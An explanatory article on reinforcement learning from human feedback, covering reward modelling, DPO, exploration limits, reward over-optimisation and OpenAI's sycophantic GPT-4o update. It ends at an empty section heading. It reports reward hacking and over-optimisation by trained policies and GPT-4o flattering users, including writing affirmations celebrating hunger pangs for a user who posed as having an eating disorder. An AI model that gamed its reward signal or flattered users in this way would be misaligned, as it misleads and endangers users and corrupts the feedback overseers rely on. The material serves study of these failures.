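# Uncertainty estimation and exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

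## Text generation as a sequential decision problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model by trial and error so that it writes answers with higher scores. Researchers first used the method on control tasks, where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. It became widely known through ChatGPT, whose makers credited it in their launch announcement.

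Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of this kind of training by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to continue text, named George W. Bush and then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through preference training among other stages, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Developers now combine RLHF with other training, such as imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF mainly affects tone, format and the other qualities that no program can check.

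Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two difficulties. The reward model is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and training pushes the language model towards the answers the reward model scores highest, even when those scores are wrong. People also judge only the answers they see, so an excellent answer that the language model never generates gets no feedback. Stating either difficulty precisely requires a formal description of how a language model generates text.

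### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From everything written so far it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Reinforcement learning has a standard description for step-by-step processes of this sort, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) fills in its parts for text:

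- **State:** the prompt x together with the tokens generated so far. At the start, the state is the prompt alone.
- **Action:** the next token.
- **Transition:** the chosen token joins the end of the text. Chance plays no part here; the same state and token always lead to the same next state. A special end marker closes the response, and nothing after it earns reward.
- **Reward:** zero for every token except the end marker, which earns R(x, y), the score of the complete response y.

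The policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state, is the language model. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same parts and adds a horizon, the maximum response length.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and the model writes "A pear". It might give "A" a probability of 0.5, then "pear" 0.1, then the end marker 0.8. The response as a whole has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. In general, writing π for the policy and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens,

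π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

The space of possible responses is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion responses of two tokens and 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, of twenty tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. A computer that had scored a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10²⁶.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, and a trained model gives them next to no probability. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that learning is far easier than the raw count suggests, because after pre-training and supervised training the probability at each step is concentrated on a few tokens. Three plausible tokens at each of twenty steps would still leave 3²⁰ responses, about 3.5 billion, which is far more than anyone could label. The narrowing can also exclude good responses. If a good response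 starts with a token outside the few candidates, it is ruled out at the first step, along with every other response that starts with that token.

### The whole response as one action

While the model is generating a response, it receives no reward and no new information from outside, so we can treat the complete response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler picks one of several arms and learns only that arm's payout. In RLHF, the context is the prompt and every possible response is an arm. People supply comparisons rather than payouts, so the learner pulls two arms and finds out only which one won. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this setup "dueling bandits".

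Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the bandit view is also better for training. They tested this on two human preference datasets, one of summaries and one of assistant dialogue. Their closest comparison is between two similar methods, one that treats each token as an action and one that treats the whole response as an action. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the whole-response method's summaries to the reference summaries 70.7% of the time, against 70.4% for the token-level method. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the token-level algorithm behind most early RLHF, did worse, at 67.6% on summaries and 29.2% and 32.0% on dialogue. The 32.0% may come from a failed run, because its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47 for the whole-response method. The comparison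 between the two similar methods is more informative, and there the whole-response method does only slightly better.

An older experiment instead favors the token-level setting. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), models trained for positive sentiment on film-review text wrote text that was less natural in the bandit setting than in a token-level one, with about the same sentiment scores. But the token-level runs used a discount factor of 0.95, which shrinks the final reward for tokens far from the end, while the bandit runs did not discount. Discounting changes the objective as well as the description of the problem, so the result is better evidence about how to spread credit over tokens than about which view is right.

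The bandit view suits preference models because people's choices between responses can determine only one number per response. The token view suits assigning credit to parts of a response, and it extends to conversations and tool use, where outside replies arrive between steps. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for giving each token its own reward, because a map from prompts to whole sentences leaves out how the model generates them. Working systems mix the two views. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes its environment as a bandit but applies a penalty at each token. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe this as a contradiction, because developers fit the reward as if for a bandit and then optimise it as if for a sequence.

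### From human choices to a reward model

Training starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. This model becomes the reference policy, π₀. It generates two or more responses to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors labelled responses to about 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

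To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how they relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a reward r(x, y) that nobody observes directly, and the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

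The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a reward. The formula also implies a fair amount of disagreement between people. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6, at which each labeller picks the better response 84% of the time.

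The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a comparison in which the person chose y⁺ over y⁻, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored the chosen response 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, typically in one pass because reward models overfit quickly. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused overfitting even within one pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together in one training step improved accuracy on unseen comparisons.

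The loss constrains the scores only on responses that people compared. On other responses, the score depends on how the network happens to generalise. The score alone does not indicate which case applies. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would reduce, are meant to provide that information.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, training looks for the policy π that maximises

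average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and responses from π. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π writes. A large β keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and a small β lets it go further in search of reward. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the logarithm is a sum over tokens, which is how a system can apply the penalty one token at a time.

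*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. The derivation is short:

1. Put both terms under one average: maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).
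2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum: minimise the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.
3. Move the reward inside the logarithm: minimise the average of log(π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))).
4. The products π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total over all responses Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper probability distribution, π★(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
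5. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π★) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The choice of π has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π★.

In words, the ideal probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. B is better: its reward is 1 and A's is 0. With β = 0.5 the weight of A is 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and the weight of B is 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.739. They sum to 1.639, so the best policy writes B with probability 0.739 / 1.639 = 0.451. Other values of β give:

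| β | Probability of B under the best policy | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The policy still produces the better response less than half the time at β = 1, because the penalty offsets most of the gain, but produces it almost always at β = 0.1.

The odds of B against A are the reference odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β), so any error in the reward gap is also divided by β and exponentiated. If the reward model overrates B by half a point, then at β = 0.1 the odds of B are exp(5), or about 148, times too high. With a small β, training can therefore turn a modest error in the score into a large change in what the model writes. This is the root cause of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

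Nobody can compute this exact solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Training instead approaches it by sampling responses. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, the current policy generates a response, and the training program compares its penalised reward with a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The program then makes the response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below.

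### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the exact solution without computing Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π★(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In the subtraction β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies, with no reward model in it. Putting the policy under training in place of π★ gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

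loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. In the two-response example, the best policy at β = 0.5 gave B a probability of 0.451 and A 0.549. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × (log(0.451/0.1) − log(0.549/0.9)) = 1, which matches the original gap.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, more strongly when the policy's implied rewards put the two in the wrong order. The developer needs no separate reward model and draws no samples during training. The change of variables does not limit what the method can learn. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, β log(π/π₀) can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect comparisons.

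The derivation treats the response as a single action, although the model writes token by token. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues show that treating each token as an action leads to the same loss. The value of a partial text is defined here as the best penalised reward that training could still obtain from that point on. Under the best policy, β log(π★/π₀) for a single token equals that token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. When these terms are summed over a response, the changes in value cancel except for the value of the prompt, which drops out of every comparison just as Z(x) did. A trained DPO model therefore implies a score for each token, and the same paper reports evidence that these scores help assign credit within a response.

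Comparisons of DPO with other methods disagree. Its inventors tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it as good as PPO or better at summaries, single-turn dialogue and control of sentiment. In tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, it scored 66.6% on summaries, against 77.9% for the best whole-response method. Lambert reads the later literature as putting reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and mentions two possible reasons. One is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the rejected one by more, and it is unclear where the lost probability goes. The other is that DPO learns from text that earlier or different models wrote. Developers still use it widely because it is much simpler to run.

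### Where the comparisons come from

In offline RLHF, people label one batch of comparisons, usually between responses from the reference policy, and all training uses that batch. Online RLHF collects comparisons in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a person or another model chooses between them, and the comparison is added to the dataset. Training on the enlarged dataset then produces the policy for the next round.

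PPO collects no new human feedback during training, although it can look like an online method because it generates new responses throughout. A fixed reward model, trained on earlier human judgements, scores those responses. If the policy moves into a region where the reward model is wrong, nothing in the training loop will correct the error.

Most real projects fall between the two. The InstructGPT paper notes that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the latest policy and fitting a new reward model to them, but most of its own comparisons came from the earlier supervised models. Lambert describes a similar range in more recent open models. Tülu 3's comparisons deliberately included some responses from the model in training. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used chosen responses from one large outside model and rejected responses from a much smaller model in the same family, on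 the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

### Passive exploration

A learner that gets feedback only on its own output learns nothing about outputs it never produces, just as a gambler learns nothing about the arms he never pulls. Xu and colleagues note that language models have this problem as much as any reinforcement learner, and that the number of possible responses makes it worse. Collecting feedback online does not remove the problem, because the standard online loop samples both responses from the current policy, so new responses appear only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

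In the two-response example, a pair of samples from the reference policy contains both A and B with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The other 82% of pairs contain the same response twice, so comparing them gives no information about which response is better. If the reference probability of B were 0.001, only about one pair in 500 would contain both responses.

In the exact solution, a reward gap of 1 with β = 0.05 makes the factor exp(gap/β) equal to exp(20), or about 485 million. A response that the reference policy writes once in 485 million samples would have about half the probability under the best policy. Passive exploration, at two samples per comparison, would need roughly 240 million comparisons to sample it once.

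Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO with just two possible responses and any β below about 0.087. For each such β, there is a reference policy for which every policy produced in at least the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a fair chance of falling short of the best achievable objective by 1/8 or more. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02, 134,000 at β = 0.01, and 36 billion at β = 0.005. Raising β avoids this exponential growth, but only because the best policy then stays close to the reference, as in the top row of the table, so there is less to find.

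The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that passive exploration fails for some reference policy, but a well-trained language model may be nothing like that policy. For everyday requests, the model probably already writes good answers sometimes, so plain sampling will find them. Xie and colleagues are interested in harder goals, such as proofs that no existing model would write but that a person could check. They argue that recognising such a result is usually much easier than producing it, so human feedback could in principle help a model write things that people can't, although the model must produce the result once before anyone can approve it.

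## Over-optimising a learned reward

Passive exploration limits what a reward model can learn, and training can exploit the errors that remain. The responses usually improve at first. Over-optimisation is the later stage, when the reward model's score still rises but the true quality of the responses falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

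Reward hacking is a wider term than over-optimisation: it means gaining reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward would not endorse, and it can happen without a learned reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions an agent that earned a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats over-optimisation as a special case of reward hacking. The distinction is useful because an experimenter can measure over-optimisation by comparing two scores, whereas someone has to look at the behaviour to judge whether it is reward hacking.

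### A large reward model in place of people

Developers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022, but human judgements cost too much for anyone to measure it carefully. The effects are small, so each measurement needs many labels, and fitting a curve needs many measurements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, treating its score as the true, or gold, reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the gold reward changed.

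They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N responses and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but a larger N still optimises more strongly against the reward model's score.

The paper prints one set of best-of-N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small reward model and 0.48 on the gold model. With N = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold model. With N = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the paper's curves average over many, but the pothole's score shows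 that the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, and leaves out any gap between the large one and what people want.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N

To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula for the KL divergence follows from ranking responses by score. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a single sample, u is uniform. For the highest-scoring of N samples, its density is N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-N, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

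With N = 100 this gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It gives 5.9 nats with N = 1,000 and 10 nats with N = 60,000, so the divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound, which is all it gives when the same response can be sampled twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for the chosen response's probability. In the earlier example, the reference policy writes the better response B with probability 0.1. Best-of-100 returns B almost every time, so the true divergence is about log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The formula is close to the true divergence for long responses, because they seldom repeat.

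### The two curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold reward from the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit:

- **Best-of-N:** gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods and between reward models. (They are α and β in the paper, but β here is the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, a is the early rate of improvement and b is the rate at which errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1).

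For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples, the gold reward falls to 1.16, despite more than 40 times as many responses. Later work has produced selection rules that perform better at large N.

The team chose the best-of-N formula using data only up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the prediction held. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

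Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore mean a lot of optimisation for best-of-N but very little for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

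### What larger models, more data and a penalty changed

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. The change was smooth enough that the team could predict the peak gold reward for a given reward model size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fit every size, and only the coefficient b fell as the reward model grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance on unseen pairs. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference to the gold reward, but training on the same comparisons four times made none. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

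At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the policy's score from the small reward model but not its gold reward. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each step, so even their runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

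### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Responses with a score of 4 then have an average gold reward of 2, because on average half of the score is noise. Responses with a score of 8 have an average gold reward of 4. Stronger selection therefore still raises the average gold reward, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

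Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that this is true at any length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, for which it is no longer true. In other experiments, the team had seen policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

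### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

The 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A prompt makes some of these responses suitable as answers, at random. Someone compares pairs of responses, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come. The policy sees the results and the prompt, then picks a response. Its average gain over a policy that knows nothing about rewards satisfies

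reward gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where

- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses,
- K is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows, in nats,
- M is the number of comparisons,
- p is the probability that a response in the pool suits a given prompt, which determines how far comparisons made for some prompts help with others.

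The proof shows separately that the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K) and that it cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The limit that a KL budget K puts on the gain in mean reward follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old policy. We apply this to f = t × (reward − mean reward), where t > 0 and the mean is taken under the old policy. The old policy chooses without regard to reward, so its reward is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and the logarithm term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

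M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so picking one yields only the average reward. At best, the policy can pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared responses. The best of m independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Adding 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of picking an uncompared response, which gains nothing, so the limit from the data is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

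For example, if σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, then log(1 + 2pM) = log 2,001, or about 7.6. Best-of-100 has a KL budget of 3.6 nats, which is smaller, so the budget limits the gain to at most 2.7. Raising the budget to 7.6 nats, roughly best-of-5,400, raises the maximum gain to 3.9, and a larger budget does not raise it further. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this ceiling only to 4.45.

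The bound is close to what a policy can achieve. With M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all. As the budgets grow, choosing from that ranking yields a gain within a factor of √2 of the bound. The same order of growth holds when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favouring the better response. The practical advice for developers is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of M.

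This bound levels off, whereas the 2022 curves turn down, because the reward models differ. The proof that the gain is achievable uses an ideal reward model, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no evidence about a response, it gets the average score. With this model, every policy's expected score equals its expected gold reward, so over-optimisation cannot occur. A neural network does not default to the average and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score. Lowering the score where an ensemble of reward models disagrees is one attempt to get closer to the ideal.

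To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward. They then examined how that peak grew with M. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

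The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, no statistical test separated them. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M) for the larger models, where its R² was 0.97 to 0.99. When the team drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed a third of them, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

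Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about practice. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also trained no policies and used no human labels; they chose among or reweighted responses from a fixed model. The gold rewards were visibly not normally distributed, so the formula can describe the data even where its assumptions fail. The assumption that rewards are independent is less realistic, since similar responses tend to be about equally good and real reward models depend on that to generalise.

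### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against those in the dataset.

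As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the models did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the good fit is weak support for the formula.

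This happens because the DPO loss constrains only the difference in implied reward, β log(π/π₀), between the two responses in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking it below. Suppose the reference policy produces the first two equally often. The loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. In the latter case, the policy nearly always produces the third response, which nobody has judged.

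Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the policy can drift in many such directions without raising the loss. In a small artificial task with one comparison, all three methods lowered the probability of both compared sequences and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A separate reward model fitted to the same comparisons is just as unconstrained outside the data, but reinforcement learning then trains the policy on its scores under a KL penalty, whereas in DPO the policy itself is unconstrained there.

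The falling probabilities are not always harmful. In the summarisation experiments, quality at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later. For DPO and SLiC, the usual training measurements, such as the loss and the accuracy of the implied reward on comparisons, were poor predictors of the win rate and gave little warning of the decline.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

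The σ√(2K) limit depends on rewards being normally distributed. Extreme values are so rare in a normal distribution that a policy must move far from the reference policy to produce them often. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though their true quality is no better than the reference policy's.

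The construction makes the policy behave normally almost all the time and rarely produce an extreme error. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. The reference policy then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that exceeds 1,000 once in a hundred responses has an average score about 15 points higher, while diverging from the reference policy by 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds 100,000 once in ten thousand responses gains the same 15 points while diverging by only 0.0024 nats. If the scores had the same variance but were normally distributed, a 15-point gain would require a divergence of about 150 nats.

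The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in many cases the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow. A bounded reward would also rule out this failure, but it would ignore real differences among extreme outcomes.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on sampled text looked roughly normally distributed, though the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search the whole space, but they found no evidence of tails heavy enough for the theorem to matter in these models.

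The fall in Gao's experiments probably occurs because errors depend on quality. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty would make true quality rise without limit, according to another of the paper's theorems. But if the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, selecting for ever higher scores returns mediocre responses with large errors, because those outnumber the excellent ones. The length example fits this pattern, since the features that inflate the score also make the answer worse. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not distinguish directions where the reward model is reliable from those where it is not.

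### Repeated rounds of feedback

Collecting fresh comparisons of the trained policy's responses addresses the problem more directly, because people then judge the responses that exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same, the gains add up to d × (a − b log d + b log k). Splitting the training into k rounds therefore adds b × d × log k to the gold reward, and each extra round adds less than the one before.

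Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million, and reward models with 70 and 160 million. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance, however the team combined comparisons from different rounds. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

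Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original supervised model each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Averaging its weights with those of an earlier policy helped overall but did not fix the worst runs.

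The flattening roughly matches the predicted log k, but it is not a real test of that formula. The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and that arrangement failed, partly because a heavily optimised policy produces outputs with too little variety to be of much use in later rounds.

Fresh comparisons can also remove a fault while reducing quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracks a bias that entered the preference data because preferred responses had it more often than rejected ones. Early rounds pushed the share of biased responses towards 100%. By then both responses in most new pairs had the bias, so the comparisons stopped rewarding it. Later rounds suppressed the bias but also reversed some of the improvement in win rate. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses, so the result may not carry over to human raters.

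A simpler idea is to give the reward model more of the policy's writing, so that it might penalise repetition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this in multi-turn conversations, where the policy continued from its own earlier replies. Many of those replies began with "Okay", a habit that is easier to spot over a whole conversation than in one response. The reward model remained easy to exploit, and the policy used the same patterns as in single-turn training.

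## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

New comparisons correct a reward model only if people reject the responses that exploit it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that did well in trials with users but turned out to be sycophantic. It agreed with people and flattered them even when this was against their interest. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

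OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, a short one that week and a longer one on 2 May.

### What OpenAI changed

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

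OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several separately weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to how user feedback was used, to memory and to data freshness. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Users rate single responses with these clicks, whereas standard RLHF data consists of comparisons by hired labellers.

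OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery lowers a response's score by 1 point on the primary signal and raises it by 1.5 points on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.25 points. If the weight is 0.8, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it.

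The company called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI gave no weights and no results from training without the thumbs signal.

### What the tests missed

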